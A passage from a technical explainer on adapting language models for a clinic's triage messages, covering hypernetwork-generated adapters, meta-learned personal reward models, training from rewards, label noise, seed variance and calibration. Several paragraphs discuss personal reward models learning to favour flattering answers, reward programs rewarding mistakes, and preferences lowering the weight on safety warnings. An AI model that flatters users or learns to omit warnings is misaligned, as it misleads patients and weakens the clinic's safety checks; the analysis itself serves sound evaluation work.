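| Text-to-LoRA | 47.8% |
| SHINE | 61.2% |
| LatentSkill | 69.4% |

LatentSkill also used 64% fewer prompt tokens than the method with written skills, averaged over ALFWorld's seen and unseen splits. Its lead over SHINE suggests that the extra training on skill documents helped. But the task records covered only eight skills, five of them for ALFWorld, and the researchers supplied the correct skill for each test. The result is promising for a company with a stable set of procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that a clinic could write a new triage policy and immediately get a reliable adapter.

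A hypernetwork can also turn criticism into an adapter. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts a task, a supervising model writes an explanation of what went wrong, and a hypernetwork converts the explanation into an adapter for the next attempt. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the success rate was 13.9% higher on ALFWorld and 18.2% higher on an online shopping test than with the usual practice of keeping the criticism in the prompt. Wen and colleagues developed the method because their agent often failed to act on criticism in its prompt, even when doing so would have helped.

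### The odd geometry of generated adapters

Adapters from a hypernetwork differ greatly from trained ones. Yang and colleagues made an adapter for each of many SQuAD passages. They measured each adapter's size, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes, and the cosine similarity between adapters for different passages.

| Adapter | Language model | Average size | Average similarity between passages |
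|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Trained on the passage | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Trained on questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Trained on the passage | Gemma 2 2B | 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Trained on questions and answers | Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 0.014 |

Adapters trained on different passages were almost perpendicular to one another. SHINE's adapters were about 25 times larger and nearly all pointed the same way. At a similarity of 0.888, only about 11% of an adapter's squared size distinguishes one passage from another. That 11% may hold the passage's content, and the rest may be a general change that lets the model answer from an adapter at all.

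This makes the adapters hard to combine. The sum of five perpendicular adapters of equal size is 2.2 times the size of one, but the sum of five SHINE adapters is about 4.8 times the size of one. When Yang and colleagues added SHINE adapters together, the F1 score fell from 56.8 for one passage to 12.2 for two and 0.0 for five. Doc-to-LoRA's score fell from 66.8 for one passage to 30.9 for two and 0.6 for ten.

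The size of the summed adapter explains the complete collapse but not all of the loss. Rescaling the sum of five SHINE adapters to the size of one raised the score only to 29.1. Yang and colleagues did better by combining the passages in the hypernetwork's internal states, before it produced an adapter. Their method scored 39.8 with five passages and 30.2 with ten. The ten-passage score is still only about half the single-passage score, which would be a problem for a clinic that needs answers from ten guidelines.

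### When the extra training is worth it

A single clinic has no reason to run meta-learning itself, because it lacks the other tasks. A company that supplies software to hundreds of clinics has those tasks and needs to do the preparation only once. It should first train plain LoRA on one clinic at a time, which needs no extra preparation, and then try Reptile. ABMLL is worth testing after that because it needs little more memory, but the published results don't show that it reliably outperforms Reptile. A better starting point will probably help less if new clinics can supply a few hundred examples each.

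Hypernetworks take far more computation to prepare. By the rule of thumb of 6N operations per training token for a model with N weights, training SHINE on six billion tokens takes about 36 billion × N operations. Leaving a 1,000-token document out of a prompt saves 2,000 × N operations. The developer would need roughly 18 million questions to save as much computation as the training used, or 180 million if caching already cuts the computation for processing the document by a factor of ten. An organisation that downloads a finished hypernetwork avoids this training, but each hypernetwork works only with the language model it was trained for. The best uses are those where the same short text would otherwise appear in a very large number of prompts and some loss of accuracy is acceptable, which excludes emergency triage.

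None of the adapted models in these experiments had more than about eight billion weights. Larger models tend to make better use of a prompt, so they might gain less from these methods, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

Generated adapters also make safety testing harder. A clinic that trains one adapter can check the adapted model's refusals once before release. A hypernetwork produces a different adapter for every document, so a good result with one document doesn't guarantee the same refusals with the next. The clinic would have to test adapters from a wide range of documents, including badly written ones, and repeat the tests whenever the hypernetwork changed.

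## Learning from a few preferences or rewards

The clinic may have no correct replies to patients to train on, only nurses' choices between drafts or scores from a program that checks each draft. Meta-learning can use a few choices to predict one person's preferences, though in the most careful comparison it did only slightly better than a single model for everyone. Training one small model with rewards on a single mathematics problem doubled its test score, apparently by bringing out abilities it mostly had already. Both kinds of feedback can also favor answers that please someone without helping them.

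### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score. To train one from choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two drafts have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the nurse chooses the first draft is 82%. The loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20 if she chooses that draft and 1.70 if she chooses the other. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss over all the choices. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, and a high score doesn't mean that a draft is good.

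The formula can give overconfident scores when it is fitted to only a few choices. If a nurse picks the shorter of two drafts eight times out of nine, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. If she picks it nine times out of nine, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. Developers therefore have to stop training early or penalise large differences.

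A single reward model for all the nurses also averages their preferences. If half of them like short replies and half like detailed ones, the model will learn that length doesn't matter, which is wrong for everyone. But a separate model for each nurse would have too little data.

### A reward model for each person

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to solve this with Meta Reward Modeling, which treats each person as a task. A user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of base functions that all users share:

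r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

Only the weights w₁ and w₂ are specific to the user. The base functions φ₁ and φ₂ compute scores from the internal signals of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward. Training follows MAML's two loops. The inner loop takes one gradient step on the user's weights, and the outer loop improves the shared starting weights and the base functions.

Suppose that φ₁ measures how fully a reply covers warning signs and φ₂ measures how brief it is. (Real base functions come out of training and needn't have such clear meanings.) Both weights start at 0.5. A nurse prefers a draft with scores of 1 and 2 to a draft with scores of 3 and 1. One inner step with a step size of 0.2 works like this:

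1. The preferred draft's reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the rejected draft's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0. The difference is −0.5, so the model gave the nurse's choice a probability of 38%.
2. The drafts differ by −2 on the first base function and by +1 on the second. The step changes each weight by 0.2 × (1 − 0.38) times that difference, which is −0.25 for w₁ and +0.12 for w₂.
3. The new weights are 0.25 and 0.62, and the probability of the nurse's choice is now 53%.

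The outer loop gives extra weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. It multiplies each user's query loss by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the loss is above or below the batch median. With the published settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and a user whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. But the main experiments used batches of only two users, so each user was compared with only one other.

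Cai and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. PRISM contains conversations between 1,287 people and language models, with an average of six conversations each, half of them for training. The other contains comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 40 people. The researchers trained the shared parts on half the people in each dataset and treated the rest as new users. On Reddit, each training user supplied 100 comparisons and each new user 50. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices, averaged over 20 random splits.

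| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward without further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Shared base functions, no meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Written description of each user, with fine-tuning (SynthesizeMe) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling with a newer Skywork-Reward | 65.2% | 69.6% |

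Most of the other methods used the older version of Skywork-Reward, so the last row isn't a fair comparison. With the same version, Meta Reward Modeling beat a single model shared by all users by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. Most of the improvement over the untrained reward model came from training on other people's choices. Meta-learning still helped, since per-user weights without it gave worse predictions on PRISM than no personalisation.

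For the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, the method also predicted 37.9% of choices correctly, compared with 37.2% without the extra weight for hard users. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but this could be due to chance rather than the model having these users' tastes backwards. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%.

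### Preferences in the prompt

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model to a new user by putting that person's past choices in the prompt, without changing the weights. In each round of training beforehand, the model sees a few choices by one user and learns to favour the answer that the same user preferred in a held-out pair. Over many users, it learns how to use such choices. FSPO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so the model can write personalised answers as well as rank them.

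This needs far more users than most organisations could recruit, so Singh and colleagues simulated them. For general questions, they wrote 1,500 personas and had GPT-4o choose between answers as each persona would. The first descriptions were too vague. If one didn't mention food, GPT-4o might choose a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers added details until the choices became consistent, which reduced the average uncertainty of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss is 0.69. They also showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs where its choice depended on the order.

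They trained Llama 3.2 3B on this data and tested it on new invented users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each method's answer beat the original model's.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Preference training without information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
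| True description of the user in the prompt | 90.9% |

FSPO won 65.7% of the time with one past choice in the prompt and 82.6% with eight. When the model first wrote its own description of the user's preferences, it did nearly as well as when it was given the true description. This version would also let a nurse at the clinic read the description of her preferences and correct it.

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO with 50 real people. Each person chose the answer they preferred in nine pairs, then compared new answers to 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate good answers 72% of the time. These preferences are too strong to be due to chance, but personalisation may not be the only reason for them. In tests with invented users, a model trained on preferences without any information about the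 user also won 72% of the time, and the human study didn't include that model. A better test would also show people answers personalised for someone else.

On PRISM, FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalised training. That gain is many times larger than any Cai and colleagues found on the same dataset. They didn't test FSPO, and the two teams used different models and may have prepared the data differently, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Until someone tests both methods on the same split, the clinic should expect a gain closer to those Cai and colleagues found.

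### How much a reward can teach

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives two examples, checking whether a mathematics answer matches the known result and whether a code patch passes its tests.

A common training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each of the model's answers with the average for that problem. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so a model that always fails learns nothing.

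This is a serious problem on unfamiliar tasks. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in some training prompts so that the model succeeds more often, then gradually remove them. They report higher success rates on five reasoning tasks with two model families. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes a related method that trains on 128 randomly chosen worked examples alongside problems that have only final answers.

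Rewards carry very little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each attempt supplies at most about one bit, since the model learns only whether its answer was right. In one of its experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight. Even the smallest adapter can therefore store far more information than the rewards supply, which fits the finding that rank-1 LoRA matches full fine-tuning when a model learns from rewards.

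The argument is about capacity, so it holds whether or not the reward is right. If the clinic's program gave full marks to any draft containing an apology and a phone number, it would supply as many bits as a good program, and the adapter would have plenty of room to learn the mistake. A rank-1 adapter could also easily memorise a nurse's preferences, since 50 choices contain at most 50 bits and the adapter has about 60,000 weights for each bit. This is a good reason to adapt only two numbers per person, as Meta Reward Modeling does.

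### Training on one example

If rewards carry so little information, a model might need very few problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. The best such problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

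Another of their examples is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The table compares several ways of using it.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Wind problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| Wind problem, reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | Not reported |
| Wind problem, reward for the correct answer | 72.8% | 79.2% |
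| 1,209 problems, reward for correct answers | 73.6% | 78.6% |

Learning from one example still took a lot of training. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the wind problem at every step, and the run lasted well over a thousand steps. It was nearly always right on that problem before step 100, but its MATH500 score kept rising long afterwards. Eventually its reasoning on the wind problem turned into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable. Part of the late improvement depended on a bonus for varied answers.

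A single problem about wind can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so the model must have already learned most of it. Before training on the wind problem, the model usually solved all of it except the final cube root, though it often rounded that correctly too. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, gave 80% of the improvement. Llama 3.2 3B, which had less mathematical training, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

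Random rewards can also improve a model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved a good deal with random or incorrect rewards, perhaps because they had memorised test problems during pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a cleaner test with two versions of an OLMo 2 model, the later of which had trained on five billion more tokens. With one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. With another set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. Since both versions learned from the same answers and random rewards, the difference must come from what they had learned before.

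Some reported gains are measurement errors. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four 7-billion-weight models before and after training on mathematics rewards. Standard scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Many of these programs look for the answer in a special box, which the trained models used more often. When Lyu counted clearly stated answers wherever they appeared, the gain was 4.0 points. A 32-billion-weight model trained with a different recipe kept almost all of its gain under this count.

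This doesn't account for Wang and colleagues' results. They used a judge model to find correct answers anywhere in the text, and the share of correct answers still rose from 35.8% to 74.6%. Rewarding correct answers also worked better than rewarding readable ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues that rewards can create new abilities, because a model that practises simple steps can learn to combine them in ways the base model couldn't.

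Both sides could be right about different tasks, but the one-example results are much better evidence that training brings out abilities the model already has than that it teaches new ones. Before training, the clinic can check whether its task is suitable by having the model answer each practice problem 20 or 30 times. If the right answer never appears because the clinic has an unusual rule, a labelled example or a sentence in the prompt will teach the rule far more efficiently than rewards will.

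### Moods, flattery and safety rules

With so little feedback, one wrong label can do a lot of harm, and a plausible error can do more than an obvious one. Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on the wind problem with four different answers marked as correct. The best MATH500 scores were 74.8% with the dataset's answer of 12.8, which is slightly off, and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. The score was only 57.0% with an answer of 4, which is wrong but which the model sometimes gave. It was 64.4% with an absurd answer, which the model never gave and so was never rewarded for.

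A nurse's choices can also reflect her mood. If she compares drafts at the end of a long shift, she may choose the shorter one every time, and the reward model will learn that as a lasting preference. Cai and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same, and note that existing datasets mostly record them at one moment. The clinic can measure this by showing each nurse some of the same pairs a week later, in the opposite order. If she reverses many of her choices, the data can't support a personal model.

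Flattery is harder to detect because the user's choice counts as correct by definition. Singh and colleagues note that PRISM includes political questions and a prompt from someone who thinks the moon landing was faked. If that person prefers answers that agree with them, an accurate personal reward model will score those answers above true ones. High accuracy on such data shows that a model can predict what people want to hear, an ability that flattery also requires.

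Neither team measured flattery. Singh and colleagues warn that personalisation could create echo chambers, but they limited their human study to harmless questions such as travel recommendations. The clinic could test for flattery by writing pairs in which one draft agrees with a patient's mistaken belief and the other politely corrects it. If the personal model scores the agreeable draft higher, the clinic shouldn't use that model to train or select replies.

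Personal rewards can also conflict with safety rules. In the worked example, one choice lowered the weight on warning signs from 0.5 to 0.25. Two more steps on the same choice would lower it to −0.08, and the model would then score a reply lower for including warning signs. Nothing in Meta Reward Modeling prevents this. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest adding safety limits during meta-training or filtering answers with a shared safety model, but they tested neither.

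The filter is the simpler choice for the clinic. All nurses should share one filter, which their preferences cannot change and which rejects any draft that omits a necessary warning. The personal model should then rank only the drafts that pass. If the clinic uses those rankings to train the model that writes the replies, it also needs to retest that model's refusals, because the filter checks only the drafts passed through it.

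## Training on a small dataset with errors in it

In a dataset of 50 messages, a single mistake can matter. Some labels may be wrong, the result may depend on luck in the training run, and the adapted model may be overconfident or learn a coincidental pattern instead of the clinic's rules. Double-checking the labels and repeating the training reduce these risks and take little effort. Testing is harder because 20 messages are too few to distinguish a good adapter from a mediocre one.

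### Wrong labels

Nurses will mislabel some messages, by accident or because they interpret the rules differently. If one label in ten is wrong, the clinic's 50 messages contain about five errors. If four of the 50 are emergencies, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them is mislabeled.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures the damage on much larger datasets. The researchers trained three models on 10,000 reviews to tell positive from negative ones, after flipping some of the labels. In other runs, they kept the labels and added typing errors to the reviews. These are the accuracies on 1,000 clean test reviews:

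| Model | No errors | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors, 40% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typing errors made almost no difference, so the clinic doesn't need to correct its patients' spelling. Wrong labels did little harm when they made up 20% of the total, but a lot at 40%. Random labeling errors largely cancel out across 10,000 examples with two possible labels, as long as most labels are right, but they can't cancel out in the same way across only four emergencies.

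The researchers flipped the labels with the most influence on training, which is a harsher test than flipping labels at random. With random flips, GPT-2 scored 82.3% at the 40% level. But real mistakes aren't random. The same paper cites an earlier finding that BERT, an older language model, coped well with random errors and much worse with realistic ones, which depend on the content of each example.

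### Does a low rank protect against wrong labels?

A low-rank adapter might resist wrong labels because it has too little capacity to memorise them. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, turns this idea into a theorem.

A rank-r adapter BA for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) weights, but some of them are redundant. For example, doubling every weight in B and halving every weight in A leaves BA unchanged. Subtracting the r² redundancies of this kind leaves r(d + k − r) independent numbers. Steele treats each training example as one condition that these numbers must satisfy. When there are more examples than independent numbers, the adapter cannot fit some ways of labelling the examples.

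For a rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the limit is 1 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 1) = 8,191 examples. The clinic has 50, so the theorem gives it no protection. The limit for a whole adapter is far higher, since the rank-16 adapter in the clinic's starting recipe has about 42 million weights. Even above the limit, the theorem proves only that some labellings are impossible to fit, and the clinic's faulty labelling might not be one of them. Steele also describes the limit as a rough guide for classification, where the right label only has to score higher than the others.

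Steele also derives a best rank, which falls slightly as the share of wrong labels rises. Under the assumptions Steele considers typical, raising that share from zero to 30% lowers the predicted best rank by 5% to 8%, for example from 16 to about 15.

Experiments on large datasets show that rank affects how well an adapter fits wrong labels. Steele trained adapters for DistilBERT, a small language model, on news articles for 50 passes. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the wrong labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 fitted nearly all of them, even when 40% of the labels were wrong. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared them on GPT-2 and found no advantage for LoRA. When 40% of labels were flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. The paper also cites an earlier study in which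 LoRA and similar methods were more robust. Whether LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning is therefore an open question for large datasets, and none of these experiments used a few dozen examples.

### Stopping before the model memorises the errors

Steele's result about timing is more useful to the clinic. Correctly labelled examples tend to push the weights in similar directions, so their gradients add up. Randomly mislabelled ones push in many different directions. The model therefore learns the real pattern first and memorises the errors later. Steele estimates the turning point as:

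t* ≈ constant × ln(1/η) / (γσ)

Here η is the share of wrong labels, γ is the learning rate and σ is the strength of the weakest real pattern that the adapter can learn. Until t*/2, training mostly lowers the loss on correctly labelled examples, and after 2t* it mostly fits the wrong labels. Since ln(1/0.1) is 2.30 and ln(1/0.3) is 1.20, a dataset with 30% wrong labels reaches the turning point t* in about half the time of one with 10%.

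The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near its starting weights, that the real patterns differ clearly in strength, and that the errors are random. If one nurse always labels chest tightness "routine appointment", those errors push the weights in the same direction, and the model may learn them as early as the correct rules, in which case stopping early won't help.

When the errors are random, the experiments match the theory. In Steele's test with 30% wrong labels, the loss on correctly labelled articles fell quickly, while the loss on mislabelled ones stayed level at first and then fell. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) reports the same order on a question set with 20% wrong labels.

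The clinic doesn't know which labels are wrong, so it can't track the losses on correctly and incorrectly labeled examples separately. It can use the starting recipe's cross-validation to check whether held-out loss rises with more training passes, the usual sign of overfitting. If staff suspect that many labels are wrong, they have another reason to choose fewer passes.

### Finding the bad labels

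Steele also looks for wrong labels by training a rank-4 adapter and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and comparing their losses on each training example. Suppose a message has the label "routine appointment". The rank-16 model gives that label a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.22, and the rank-4 model gives it 30%, for a loss of 1.20. Subtracting the rank-4 loss from the rank-16 loss gives −0.98. A large negative difference suggests that the bigger adapter memorised a label that doesn't fit the general pattern, so a person should check it.

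On news articles with 30% wrong labels, the method found 91% of the errors, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Both figures were about 80% on film reviews. Accuracy on the news task was 91.5% with or without the method, so the method's value lies in showing people which labels to check.

The theory behind the method requires far more wrong labels than the smaller adapter can fit. For a rank-4 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means far more than 32,752, but the clinic has about five. Steele's experiments may not have met the condition either. The standard film review dataset has 25,000 training reviews, so 30% noise gives 7,500 wrong labels, well below the rank-4 adapter's limit of about 73,500 across its 12 matrices. The method may work because the two adapters learn errors at different speeds, but nobody has shown that it works with 50 examples.

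With a dataset this small, having a second nurse label the messages is a better way to find errors. Suppose two nurses label all 50 messages without seeing each other's answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently and with any wrong label equally likely. They will disagree on about nine messages, which they can discuss. The other 41 will contain an average of 0.2 errors, compared with five in the original 50. Real nurses tend to make mistakes on the same difficult messages, so more errors than this will remain. The clinic can also check the messages whose labels the model gave the lowest probabilities when they were held out in cross-validation.

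### Luck in the training run

A number called the seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting numbers in A and the order of the examples. The experiment with flipped review labels included three more runs of Llama-2-7B at the 40% level, each with a different seed. Their accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, the last of which is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

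Results can vary widely with the random seed, even without added errors. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large on 13 benchmark tasks, using five seeds for each. The table shows four of the tasks. Agreement is the share of test questions on which two runs gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of runs.

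| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 69.6% | 18.2 points | 71.8% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 67.6% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.2 points | 94.8% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer the question? | 94.5% | 0.2 points | 96.8% |

On BoolQ, accuracy hardly changed between runs, but two runs gave different answers to about one question in 20. In a clinic, the same patient's message could get a different label depending on the random seed. Small datasets tended to give less stable results, but the correlation was weak, and one task with a fairly large dataset was among the least stable.

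Results still vary between seeds with LoRA. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the spread across 15 seeds differed fivefold between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and a few LoRA runs did especially badly. With well-chosen learning rates, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median, so some apparently unlucky runs are due to a badly chosen learning rate. Very low ranks may also be less stable. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-weight model to write database queries. The standard deviation across three seeds was 6.3 points at rank 2, 3.6 at rank 16 and 0.8 with full fine-tuning.

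Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how easily chance differences between training runs can mislead researchers. They trained LoRA adapters to make large models reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. Then they repeated one configuration with three random seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range exceeded the effect of every change they had made to the data or recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions. In one comparison, 15,607 examples chosen for quality had scored only half a point higher than the same number chosen at random.

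They estimate the number of runs needed to detect a real difference Δ when runs have a standard deviation of σ:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

If σ is 4.4 points, as estimated from these three runs, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each version, and detecting 3.2 points takes about 40. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the evidence comes from one configuration of one model. Some behavior varied less than accuracy. All three trained models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Much of the bad run's low score coincided with failures to give answers in the requested form, which happened 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs.

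A statistically significant result from a single seed can disappear when training is repeated with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), results with one seed seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, and one of the increases was statistically significant. Runs with three new seeds showed no improvement. The significance test had accounted for random variation in the choice of test items but not in training.

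Recording the seed doesn't guarantee that someone can repeat the run. *AQLoRA* (2026) found that three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the training software did not force the chip to do its calculations the same way each time. The clinic should therefore save the adapter file itself.

Training on a small dataset is quick to repeat. The clinic's runs take at most 50 steps, so it can easily train with five seeds. It should report all five results and not pick the seed with the best test score. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of five will beat the average by about five points through luck alone. The clinic could also average the five models' probabilities for each message, which takes five times as much computation per answer but makes the result depend less on any one run. Seeds can affect safety scores too, so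 the clinic should keep all five adapters for those tests.

### Overconfidence

A model that has learned all its training examples can still lower its loss by assigning higher probabilities to their labels. Raising the probability of a correct label from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Many passes over a few examples therefore push the probabilities of the model's predicted labels towards 100%, even on new messages that it gets wrong.

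Expected calibration error measures the resulting gap. Suppose the clinic tests a model on 100 messages and groups them by the probability of the chosen label:

| Stated probability | Messages | Average stated probability | Actually correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 80% | 16 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.13. The last row is the most dangerous for patients, because if the clinic lets the software handle every message with a predicted probability above 90%, ten of those 50 messages will get the wrong label.

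ECE is unreliable on very small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated model labels five messages with 80% confidence each, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by 13 points on average, just by chance. Twenty test messages in four such groups would therefore give an ECE of about 0.13, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

LoRA does not reliably reduce overconfidence. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared it with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa. LoRA had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on QNLI (0.036 against 0.072) but a higher one on RTE (0.124 against 0.104).

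The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. A model computes a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before this conversion. With scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the four triage labels, the top label has a probability of 83% without scaling and 58% with T = 2. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The clinic has to fit only one number, T, and can do so with the held-out predictions from cross-validation.

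Bayesian methods go further. Like ABMLL, they replace fixed adapter weights with a range of plausible ones. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small matrix of random numbers to each of A and B, and learns during training how those numbers should vary. To answer a question, the method draws several versions of the adapter and averages their probabilities. If four versions give "emergency" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 65%, so the disagreement lowers the model's confidence.

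Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. WinoGrande-S is a small dataset of sentences with ambiguous references, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions. The Laplace method in the table trains an ordinary adapter and then estimates how uncertain its weights are.

| Method | Accuracy, WinoGrande-S | ECE, WinoGrande-S | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 68.0% | 0.308 | 0.261 |
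| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 0.128 | 0.046 |
| Laplace | 66.9% | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.092 |

Bayesian-LoRA was clearly best on the first dataset, but temperature scaling was best on the second. Bayesian-LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as plain LoRA. It took 1.5 times as long to answer with two versions of the adapter, and 2.8 times as long with the four versions used for these results. The Laplace method took about 4.4 times as long per answer.

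*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler kind of uncertainty. Its method, DALorRA, gives each of the eight rank-1 parts of a rank-8 adapter a switch with a learned probability of being on, then averages predictions over ten random settings of the switches. On WinoGrande-S with Llama-3.1-8B, this cut ECE from 0.170 to 0.078 with almost no change in accuracy. The Laplace method lowered ECE further, to 0.042, but lost nearly two points of accuracy. DALorRA trained in 60% to 72% of the time plain LoRA took, but evaluation took six to eight times as long.

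No method is best in every setting, and all of these experiments had far more test data than the clinic has. The clinic should start with temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation. A Bayesian adapter makes sense if the clinic plans to route messages by confidence and temperature scaling leaves too many high-confidence errors.

### Shortcuts and unrepresentative examples

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) creates one on purpose by keeping only the positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and the negative ones that don't. A model trained on these reviews learns to predict "positive" whenever a review mentions ambiance. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), this happens because the process that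 produced the data links the shortcut to the real task, and the model can't tell them apart from training alone.

In a small dataset, links between irrelevant features and labels arise by chance. Suppose patients' messages have 200 irrelevant features, such as a mention of a weekday or a spouse, and each feature appears independently in one message out of five. About five of these features will appear in at least three of the clinic's four emergencies. Testing on held-out messages exposes most of these coincidences, but it doesn't expose a link created by how the clinic collected the data, such as an automatic footer shared by all the emergencies because they came from the night staff's inbox.

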